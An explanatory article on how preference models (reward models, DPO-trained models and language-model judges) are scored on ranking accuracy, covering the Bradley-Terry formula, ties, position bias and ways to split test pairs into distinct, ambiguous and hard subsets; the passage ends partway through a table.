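# Ranking accuracy of preference models on distinct, ambiguous and hard preference pairs

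## Preference pairs and the models that rank them

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that records which one somebody preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. AI developers collect these pairs to teach language models, the programs behind chatbots, what sort of answer people want, and they keep some pairs back for testing. A preference model is any model that takes a prompt and two responses and ranks one above the other. Its ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs on which it ranks the chosen response first.

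A single accuracy figure combines very different kinds of pairs. Some pairs contain a good answer and a useless one. In others, competent readers disagree about which answer is better, so the label could easily have gone the other way. There are also pairs in which one response is clearly better, but a reader will miss this without checking. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy and still often prefer answers that look good but are wrong.

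In formal work, a preference pair is a triplet, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write as (x, y⁺, y⁻) in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected response. The label means only that the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be correct, or both wrong.

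Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. Lambert argues that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models. Pukdee and colleagues add that people find it easier to state a preference than to score items consistently.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then train a preference model on labelled pairs and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the preference model. Some also use the preference model after training to pick the best of several answers. Ranking errors matter in both uses because the preference model judges the answers in place of a person, who never sees them.

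### Who labels the pairs

Paid annotators produce much of the human data. They typically see two answers side by side and mark their preference on a scale. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used in its early work, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Ordinary users also label pairs when a chatbot shows them two answers and they click on one.

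Whatever the scale, developers usually reduce the annotator's rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so "much better" and "barely better" become the same label. This removes direct evidence that could later help separate clear pairs from doubtful ones.

Language models now do much of the labelling, mostly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. In one method, which the UltraFeedback dataset made popular, a model rates several responses to a prompt, and the highest-rated response is then paired with a lower-rated one. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. When these labels are used for testing, random human errors lower every model's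 accuracy, whereas a systematic bias in the labelling model, such as favouring long answers, can give a high score to any tested model with the same bias.

Some preference pairs can be labeled without a judge. A developer can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. The developer can also prompt a model twice, with and without an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", and use a short program to check which response complies. These labels are about as reliable as the check used to produce them, but they cover only qualities that a program can check.

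### Three kinds of preference model

A reward model gives each response a numerical score. It is usually an existing language model with one small layer added on top. The language model processes the prompt x and the response y together, and the added layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into the score, r(x, y). To rank a pair, one runs the model on each response and compares the scores.

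**Models trained with DPO.** Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model itself on the pairs, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and it measures the change against a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this training. The resulting language model still writes answers, but it also contains a reward:

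r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to response y, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and β is a positive constant that the developer sets. If training makes one response four times as likely as before and another half as likely, then with β at 0.1 and natural logarithms, the first gets a reward of about 0.14 and the second about −0.07, so the model ranks the first higher. The reward depends on the change in probability, so a stock phrase that was already likely before training gets no reward for remaining likely.

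The formula comes from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference model. For any reward r, Rafailov and colleagues start from the known best solution to that problem:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives the log-ratio above plus β · log Z(x). That last term would take a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference between their rewards.

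**Language-model judges.** The third approach is to give a general-purpose language model the prompt, both responses and instructions, and ask which response is better. A widely copied set of instructions, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the judge to compare the responses, explain briefly, disregard their order and length, and finish with A, B or a tie. The judge needs no special training, although some developers train models for the job and call them generative reward models. Developers can also get a ranking from the same model in other ways, such as scoring each response separately or using the probability of the word "Yes" when the prompt asks whether a response is good.

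According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), reward models take little compute to run but provide no explanation for why one response ranked higher. Off-the-shelf judges have broad world knowledge, but a response's style easily biases their rankings.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reward models with DPO-style ones trained from the same six language models, on the same data and with the same loss, so that only the way of computing the reward differed. The DPO-style models relied more on the particular words in a response. They tended to be less accurate than the reward models on paraphrased or translated test responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

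The same paper shows that ranking and writing are separate skills. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to tell valid from invalid Hamiltonian cycles (routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start). As a DPO-style ranker, the model was right on 99.3% of test pairs, but it never produced a valid route when asked for one.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compared all three kinds of model on one benchmark, where each prompt calls for a particular style and only one of four responses fits it. The best system, a reward model, ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly. Of two models from the Tulu 3 family, the reward model reached 62.7% and the DPO model 55.4%. The widest spread came from one general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored from 43.8% to 66.8% depending on how Zhou and Li extracted its judgment. Its lowest score, which is below chance, came from rating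 each response on its own. Ties are a likely cause, since Zhou and Li count a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher. The result concerns one benchmark about style, but it is a good reason to check how a judge produced its rankings before comparing it with other judges.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Reward models and DPO usually share one assumption about where labels come from. It goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on turning paired comparisons into scores. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, then

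P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the rewards are equal, the difference is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is 1/2. With a difference of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. With a difference of 3, exp(−3) is about 0.05 and the probability is 95%. If p is the probability that one annotator picks A, two independent annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which gives the last column below.

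| Reward difference r_A − r_B | Chance that an annotator picks A | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The developer has labels but no rewards, so training adjusts the model until its rewards make the observed labels as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). It is 0.69 when the two responses get equal rewards, 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 3, and 3.05 when it is lower by 3.

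The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a reward of 2.4 means nothing by itself, and comparing it with a reward for a different prompt is risky.

The formula doesn't specify where the randomness in a label comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to it. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the annotator picks whichever response comes out higher. Each annotator's choice is therefore fixed, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a particular bell-shaped curve across annotators (the logistic distribution), the result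 is the Bradley-Terry formula. When the true values differ by 1, the better response has a 73% chance of being picked under the logistic distribution and 84% under the normal distribution, while a difference of 0 gives 50% under both.

When two responses are nearly equal, the label depends partly on chance. At a reward difference of 1, even a model that always ranks the better response first will differ from about 27% of single labels. Repeated labels would show which pairs are close, but preference datasets rarely include them. Sun and colleagues contrast public chatbot arenas, which have more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with reward modelling, where a given response typically appears in only one comparison. A single label can't show whether annotators would split 95–5 or 55–45 on a pair.

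Disagreement is easy to see when researchers do collect several opinions on the same pair. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people who compared the same pair of written arguments agreed only 56% of the time. If all those pairs had the same reward difference, the formula would put that difference at about 0.7, which corresponds to a preference split of roughly 67 to 33. People were more consistent on pairs whose arguments a language model had earlier given clearly different ratings.

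*SocialArena* (2026) had three annotators label each item with one of four options. All three agreed on 39% of items and all three differed on 8%, whereas random guessing would have produced 6% full agreement and 37.5% full disagreement. The labels are therefore informative, although at least one annotator disagreed with the others on most items. The 39% is not directly comparable with agreement rates from studies with fewer annotators or options, because full agreement is harder to reach with three people and four options.

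Real preferences may not follow the formula. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula gives each pair a difference of 1, so the difference between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. People who choose by different criteria on different pairs can easily break that rule, and may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula does hold when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one. When it doesn't hold, training with enough data still finds the closest probabilities that the formula can express. The point about near-equal responses holds either way, since it requires only that people differ and that the pair is close enough for their differences to matter.

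### Three example pairs

The following pairs are invented. In the first and third, the label names the response that is in fact better.

| Pair | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nosebleed (distinct) | How do I stop a nosebleed? | Sit up, lean forward a little and pinch the soft part of your nose for ten minutes. | Nosebleeds are when the nose bleeds. Many people have noses. |
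| Birthday (ambiguous) | Write a one-line birthday message for my colleague Sam. | Happy birthday, Sam! May there be cake and no meetings. | Wishing you a very happy birthday, Sam, and a wonderful year ahead. |
| Discount (hard) | A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount. What was the original price? | $50. | Let's work through this carefully. The discount was 20%, and 20% of $40 is $8. Adding the discount back gives $40 + $8 = $48. The original price was $48. |

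Almost any annotator would label the nosebleed pair the same way. In Bradley-Terry terms the reward difference is 3 or more.

The birthday pair has a difference near 0. Some people like the joke and others find it flippant, and neither group is wrong. A second annotator might well reverse the label, so ranking the warmer message first doesn't indicate a defect in the model.

The discount pair can also divide annotators, but for another reason. The rejected response is longer, shows its working and sounds careful, so annotators in a hurry may well pick it. Those who check the arithmetic will find that 20% off $48 leaves $38.40, while 20% off $50 leaves $40.

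## Computing ranking accuracy

To compute ranking accuracy, one scores both responses in every test pair, marks the pair 1 if the chosen response scores higher and 0 otherwise, and averages the marks. For K pairs and a score s, the formula is

accuracy = (1/K) · Σ 1[ s(x, y⁺) > s(x, y⁻) ]

The sum runs over all K pairs. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The model margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, so the indicator depends only on whether the margin is positive.

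The table shows an invented test of a reward model on eight pairs from five prompts. Prompt A has one chosen response and four rejected ones, which makes four pairs.

| Pair | Prompt | Chosen score | Rejected score | Margin | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | B | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
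| 6 | C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | D | 2.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 8 | E | −0.4 | 1.7 | −2.1 | 0 |

Five of the eight marks are 1, so the accuracy is 62.5%.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) treats ranking accuracy as an estimate of the probability that the model's order agrees with the label on a random pair from a larger population, of which the test set is a sample. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the scoring rule and the population of pairs as well as the model. Li tested eight Qwen2.5 language models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models, and found high agreement on pairs about code but lower agreement on pairs about safety and refusals. A benchmark with a larger share of code pairs would have given the same models higher scores.

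### Which score to compare

A reward model produces one score per response, but a language model can score a response in at least three ways. The first is the raw log-probability of the response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The second is the length-normalized log-probability, which is that sum divided by the number of tokens. The third is the DPO reward from the previous section, which is relative to the reference model.

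These scores can give different rankings for the same pair. Suppose the useful answer in the nosebleed pair has 20 tokens and the useless one has 12. The numbers below are invented, and the last three rows come from the same language model.

| Score | Chosen | Rejected | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 2.1 | −0.8 | Chosen |
| Raw log-probability | −24.0 | −21.6 | Rejected |
| Length-normalized log-probability | −1.2 | −1.8 | Chosen |
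| Relative to reference model (β = 0.1) | 0.40 | −0.10 | Chosen |

The raw score ranks the useless answer first because it is shorter. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so longer responses tend to score lower. Length normalization corrects for this but can favor long responses instead. In the discount pair, the correct answer "$50." might have three tokens and a log-probability of −6, while the wrong answer has 60 tokens and a log-probability of −30. The raw score ranks the correct answer first. The normalized score ranks the wrong answer first, at −0.5 per token against −2, because each word of a fluent explanation is easy to predict from the words before it.

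Length normalization has a large effect on accuracy on real test sets. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, scored 14 open language models with and without it. On the test split of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit replies ranked by upvotes, accuracies were 23% to 25% with raw log-probability and 41% to 45% with length normalization. On a set of synthetic instructions, Zephyr-7B-DPO, a chat model trained with DPO, got 79.6% with the raw score and 95.1% with the normalized one.

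Chen and colleagues regard the raw score as more meaningful for a model that writes answers, because the model generates text from the raw probabilities and it is unclear how to generate text from length-normalized ones. They reserve the term "ranking accuracy" for scores based on the model's own probabilities. They use "reward accuracy" for accuracy on the score relative to the reference model, which RewardBench uses for DPO models. A DPO model can do well on one and badly on the other, as the nosebleed table shows, so an accuracy figure for such a model means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

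### Chen and colleagues on DPO and wrong orders

In a 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues tested the common belief that preference training teaches a language model to give preferred answers a higher probability. They took 1,000 examples from each of six datasets, including UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. On most of these datasets, preference-trained models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. The main exception was the synthetic instructions dataset.

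To find out how much better the models could have done, the paper derives an idealized accuracy. This is the accuracy after perfect training on true vote shares, where the vote share α is the fraction of annotators who prefer the chosen response. Perfect training gives a model π* with

π*(y⁺ | x) / π*(y⁻ | x) = [ π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

If three of four annotators prefer the chosen response, α/(1 − α) is 3. With β at 0.1, the last factor is 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. A perfectly trained model would then rank the chosen response first unless the reference model made the rejected one more than 59,000 times as likely. With β at 1, the factor is only 3, and the trained model would keep many of the reference model's wrong rankings.

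Chen and colleagues computed actual and idealized ranking accuracy for four preference-trained models on pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with four human votes per pair. Actual accuracy was 40% to 42% with raw scores and 53% to 54% with normalized ones. Idealized accuracy was 73% to 99%, which leaves gaps of 19 to 59 percentage points. Those figures are medians over five values of β from 0.01 to 10, because the β of some models was unknown. The choice of β changes the size of the gaps, but every model falls at least 19 points short even with the least favourable value.

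The paper then investigates the cause by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run it shows in detail, the loss fell steadily, but at the best checkpoint DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order. Most of the improvement came from wider margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

The nosebleed pair shows how this happens. Suppose the reference model's log-probabilities were −28.0 for the useful answer and −20.6 for the useless one, a gap of 7.4 in the wrong direction. Training then changes these to −24.0 and −21.6, which closes 5.0 of the gap. DPO's loss on the pair depends only on this change in the gap, scaled by β. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.47, although the useless answer is still more likely. The loss has to fall to 0.39 before the order flips. In general, if the reference model's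 gap in the wrong direction is c, the order becomes correct exactly when the loss on the pair falls to −log σ(βc), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

For a gap of 20, that threshold is 0.13. A difference of only 0.2 per token produces a gap that large over 100 tokens. DPO also gives a pair less weight as the gap closes, from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.12 once a gap of 20 has closed. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs with the largest gaps in the wrong direction were much longer than the easy pairs, and that in most of the easy pairs the chosen response was clearly better.

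Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, built on the finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs and changed the loss to put less weight on them. Their version beat DPO on two chat benchmarks, which suggests that the weight DPO puts on misranked pairs is partly wasted.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that DPO's loss can keep falling while the model still favours the rejected response. They also show that a wrong ranking does not always mean training failed. RLHF penalizes distance from the reference model, so if the true reward difference is 1 and β is 0.1, even the best possible solution leaves the rejected response more likely whenever the reference model favours it by more than 10 in log-probability.

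*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows another way a model can learn the wrong order. Its example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model so simple that raising the first response's probability must lower the second's. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO gave the three responses probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, ranking the best one last. With ten comparisons of each kind, the best response ranked first, with a probability of 0.48. The mix of training pairs decided the order because the model could not fit all of them at once.

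The "below 60%" figure does not hold on other tests. Li also used length-normalized log-probabilities, and the Qwen2.5 models scored from 61.5% to 77.1% on RewardBench. Both the models and the pairs differ from those in the 2024 paper, but the 61.5% came from a model with only half a billion parameters and no instruction training, so easier pairs probably explain much of the difference.

### Ties

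Pair 6 in the first table has equal scores, so the accuracy on the eight pairs depends on how ties are counted. The strict formula treats the tie as an error, which gives 62.5%. Chen and colleagues' definition treats it as correct, which gives 75%. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives half credit, which results in 68.8%. Dropping the pair gives 71.4%.

Giving ties half credit is the easiest rule to defend. Under this rule, a model that gives every response the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing. It would get 0% if ties counted as wrong and 100% if they counted as correct. The choice of rule hardly affects the accuracy of reward models, whose scores have many decimals and rarely coincide, but it matters a great deal for a judge that rates each response from 1 to 10.

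Labels can also be tied. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) counted how often this happens. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave both responses the same quality score in 17.0% of 383,000 pairs. Among conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on two answers, 29.4% ended in a tie. Some datasets label one response as chosen even when the two are tied. In a binarized version of UltraFeedback, which has only chosen and rejected responses, 12.1% of pairs are tied. In one of these pairs, the prompt asks for Ninette de Valois's profession. Both answers say ballet and scored 8.5, but the dataset lists one as chosen and the other as rejected.

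Suppose a model ranks 80% of the untied pairs correctly and never gives two responses the same score. Its accuracy then depends heavily on what the tester does with tied labels:

| Treatment of tied labels | 17.0% tied, as in UltraFeedback | 29.4% tied, as in Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pairs out | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Pick a chosen response at random | 74.9% | 71.2% |
| Require the model to give a tie | 66.4% | 56.5% |

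The last row follows *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of automatic metrics for machine translation. It defines accuracy as the share of all pairs that a metric either ranks correctly or correctly scores as tied. This gives a model credit for recognizing equal quality, which it would not get if tied pairs were left out. But a model with continuous scores needs a tolerance, a margin below which two scores count as equal. Chen and colleagues used 0.01 when they included tied labels, and Zephyr-7B-DPO's normalized accuracy on AlpacaFarm dropped from 54.3% to 42.3%. The tolerance must suit the scale of the model's scores, since 0.01 can be tiny for one model's rewards and large for another's.

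Guo and colleagues build the tolerance into the preference formula instead. They subtract a constant α, unrelated to the vote share above, from the reward difference, so that one response has to be clearly better to win:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − α)))

The probability that neither response wins becomes the probability of a tie. When α is 0.5 and the rewards are equal, each response wins 38% of the time and 24% of comparisons are ties. A model trained this way can learn from tied pairs without treating either response as worse.

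### Averaging over pairs or prompts

Prompt A supplies half of the eight pairs in the table. Averaging the accuracies of the five prompts gives 40%, rather than the 62.5% computed over all pairs, because A and D get 100% and the other three get 0%. The four pairs from prompt A also share a chosen response, so a single high score for that response makes all four correct.

When a dataset has several responses per prompt, some prompts can contribute more pairs than others, since four ranked responses yield six pairs and two yield only one. Averaging accuracy over pairs works well for questions about pairs, such as how many of a training set's labels a reward model would reproduce. Averaging over prompts is better when each prompt represents one user request.

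Benchmarks also average accuracy over categories. Zhou and Li report 70.0% for the best model on RMGAP. This is the plain mean of its accuracies on chat, writing, reasoning and safety, so each category counts equally however many pairs it has. On RewardBench, Guo and colleagues average the categories in the same way, while Li pools all the pairs, so their figures would differ even for the same model with the same scores.

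### Presentation order for judges

The order of the two responses doesn't affect a reward model, but it may change the choice of a judge that reads both in one prompt. If the test always puts the chosen response first, a judge that always picks the first response gets 100% accuracy.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge about each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose that on 100 pairs a judge picks the chosen response in both orders 60 times, the rejected response in both orders 10 times, and whichever response comes first 30 times. Counting only pairs judged correctly in both orders gives an accuracy of 60%. Giving half credit for the inconsistent pairs raises it to 75%, which is also the expected accuracy when the judge is asked once per pair in random order. Dropping the inconsistent pairs gives 86%, but this overstates accuracy because it removes the pairs that were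 difficult for the judge.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, studied these order effects in nine language models that chose wall colours for a child's room, and in three that compared job applicants' résumés. The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, so a correction based on one sort of pair could worsen the order effect on another. For the two-way colour comparisons, the researchers selected pairs because the models' answers changed with the order, so the study doesn't show how often this happens with judges in general.

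A model that changes its answer when the options are swapped may still prefer one of them. Yin and colleagues give an example in which a model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer, it picks the first option in both orders. Averaging the two answers gives each option 50%, which hides the preference for b. At a higher temperature, the answers vary. If the first option's value varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction, b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall.

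When the researchers repeated 12 colour comparisons many times at temperature 1, eight showed a statistically significant preference. Half credit can therefore understate a judge's ability to distinguish between options. Repeating each question recovers some of that ability but takes more compute, and the resulting accuracy applies only if the judge will also be asked repeatedly in use.

### More than two responses and more than one wording

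Some datasets rank three or more responses to a prompt. Chen and colleagues count such an item as correct only if the model reproduces the entire order. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so random guessing succeeds 4.2% of the time. On UltraFeedback, their models' accuracy was between 2.1% and 3.5% with length-normalized scores. These figures are not comparable to an ordinary pairwise accuracy of 50%, because a partly correct order earns no credit. A model that swaps only the two middle responses scores 0, although it ranks five of the six pairs correctly.

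Zhou and Li also report best-of-N accuracy for RMGAP, which counts an item as correct only if the model ranks the fitting response above all three others. Guessing gives 25%. The highest result was 49.3%, from Qwen3-235B, a large language model that ranked all four responses in a single answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model with the 70.0% pairwise accuracy, got 49.2%. If its three comparisons per item were independent, 70% accuracy on each would give only 34%. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster within items, as one low score for the fitting response can make all three comparisons wrong. Best-of-N accuracy is closer than pairwise accuracy to how developers use a preference model to pick one answer from several.

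RMGAP also has three wordings of each prompt with the same meaning. Zhou and Li call a model consistent on an item if it ranks the four responses identically under all three. Here the two leading models separate:

| Model and method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
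| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rates each response alone | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The first two rows have nearly the same accuracy, but a change of wording alters the large model's ranking far more often. Greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about four times as consistent when it rated responses one at a time, but its pairwise accuracy fell to little better than chance.

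### What ranking accuracy leaves out

The indicator keeps only the sign of the margin, so pairs 5 and 8 in the first table count as equal errors, although the model got one wrong by 0.3 and the other by 2.1. Likewise, pair 4 counts as much as pair 1, even though a small change in either of pair 4's scores could reverse its ranking.

Accuracy also stays the same under any monotone rescaling of the scores, meaning one that preserves their order. If every score in the table is multiplied by 10, the accuracy is still 62.5%, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model's probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response in pair 4 rises from 55% to 88%. At most one of those probabilities can be right, and ranking accuracy does not show which. That requires a separate test of calibration, which compares the model's probabilities with how often annotators prefer the chosen response.

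Li recommends reporting the average margin alongside accuracy. With length-normalized log-probabilities, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction training, had almost the same accuracy on RewardBench (72.3% and 72.6%), but their average margins were 0.27 and 0.20. The smaller model separated the responses more widely on average without ranking more pairs correctly. However, a few responses with very improbable words can dominate the average. It also depends on the units of the score, so it is a poor way to compare a reward model with a language model.

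## Sorting the test pairs into three subsets

Interpreting a model's mistake on a pair requires knowing how reliable the pair's label is and how difficult it is to see which response is better. Distinct pairs have a reliable label and an obvious difference in quality. Hard pairs also have a reliable label, but the difference is subtle, or surface features such as length favour the worse response. Ambiguous pairs lack a reliable label because competent annotators split between the two responses, so a single vote is close to random. Among the earlier examples, the discount pair is hard and the birthday pair is ambiguous.

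The two responses in an ambiguous pair don't have to be similar. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other 53. The difference is obvious, but some people want the detail and others don't.

"Distinct", "ambiguous" and "hard" are working definitions because researchers have no standard names or thresholds for these subsets. Many studies use a single scale from easy to hard, which mixes reliability with difficulty.

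### The trouble with a single scale

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, has some of the closest wording, contrasting "more distinct responses" with similar ones. Meta's annotators marked how much better the preferred response was, and the researchers computed ranking accuracy for each mark:

| Annotator's mark | Safety reward model, safety pairs | Helpfulness reward model, helpfulness pairs |
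|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

The bottom row includes both pairs where annotators were sure of a tiny difference and pairs where they could not decide. The Meta researchers attribute the decline to subjective judgments and nuanced differences, and note that annotators agreed less on similar responses. An accuracy of 55.3% could mean that the model misses subtle differences, that the labels are nearly random, or both.

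The same problem arises in *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026), where people compared two ways of dividing an image into objects. The researchers sorted the pairs into three tiers by the difference in measured quality. People agreed with the reference choice on 96.7% of easy pairs, 95.3% of medium ones and 84.0% of hard ones. The paper describes the choice in the hard tier as "genuinely ambiguous", but if people had chosen at random on every hard pair, agreement would be 50%. A rate of 84% could arise if they chose at random on 32% of the pairs and always matched the reference on the rest.

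Responses with similar ratings can still have a reliable order. In *VideoJudge* (2025), two annotators compared 250 pairs of answers about videos, with one answer rated 2 and the other 3. The researchers chose these ratings because the models that wrote and rated the answers disagreed most often there. The annotators still agreed with each other on 94.8% of the pairs, and each matched the intended label on more than 92%.

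*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), which describes a system that ranks products for online shoppers, measures difficulty and reliability separately. It creates difficult comparisons by pairing products that are adjacent in an existing ranking. To judge reliability, it uses language models from three families, which compare each pair in both orders and may abstain. The gold tier contains the 1,843 pairs on which all three gave the same verdict, and the silver tier contains the 4,445 on which two agreed and one abstained.

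The size of these tiers depends heavily on how often each model abstains. Qwen3.5-122B gave a verdict on only 18.6% of the 10,511 released pairs (about 1,955), so the gold tier could not have been much larger, however reliable the other labels were.

### Repeated votes

The most direct way to measure reliability is to ask several people. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, did this for pairs of jokes, chatbot responses and summaries. They classed a pair as clear if at least four of five annotators agreed. For the summaries, which had 7 to 23 annotators per pair, they required a majority of at least 80%. They classed all other pairs as disputed. They chose 750 clear and 750 disputed pairs from each dataset, so the even split does not reflect how common disputed pairs are.

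A pair of jokes also counted as clear if it received four votes for "neither", because people can agree that a pair has no winner. Such pairs belong with the tied labels discussed earlier, outside the three subsets.

*Beyond correlation* (2024) sorts MT-Bench items into finer groups, with full agreement, 80% agreement, and 60% agreement or less. But with so few votes, chance has a large effect on which group an item falls into. The table shows how often a pair would pass each of three possible rules if annotators voted independently, counting agreement on either response.

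| True vote share | At least 4 of 5 agree | All 5 agree | At least 8 of 10 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 6% | 11% |
| 70% | 56% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 92% | 59% | 93% |

More than a third of coin-flip pairs, those with a vote share of 50%, pass a four-of-five rule. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are coin flips and the other half have a vote share of 90%. Of the pairs that pass the rule, 29% would be coin flips. Requiring all five votes to agree lowers this to 10%, but removes 41% of the pairs with a 90% share. Collecting ten votes and requiring at least eight to agree excludes nearly as many coin-flip pairs and keeps almost all the pairs with a 90% share.

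Zhang and colleagues instead looked for disagreement, calling a pair diverging if any annotators preferred opposite responses, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. This covered 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. A pair is more likely to meet this kind of rule when it has more votes. If 90% of annotators would prefer the same response, the chance of at least one dissent is 27% with three votes and 34% with four, so the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 percentages are not strictly comparable.

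More votes can't correct a mistake that most annotators make. Five people in a hurry might all choose the $48 answer in the discount pair. In *VideoJudge*, both annotators chose the wrong response, according to the intended labels, in 4.4% of cases. Votes only measure agreement, so when a pair has a right answer, someone also needs to check it.

### Stated strength and rating gaps

Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer a response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people rate each pair from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero, so that people would look for small differences. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of the pairs because those three ratings spanned more than two points, and another 22% because the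 average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Part of that rise is automatic, because the procedure removes ratings that disagree. This can hide a split among annotators. If five annotators give 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2, the three most similar ratings are all 2, so the pair enters the dataset as a confident preference. The next table applies this rule and the two vote rules described above to the same ratings.

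| Five ratings | Clear if at least 4 of 5 agree | Diverging if anyone dissents, unless all ratings are slight | Average of the 3 closest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 1, −1 | Clear | Diverging | Keep, strength 2 |
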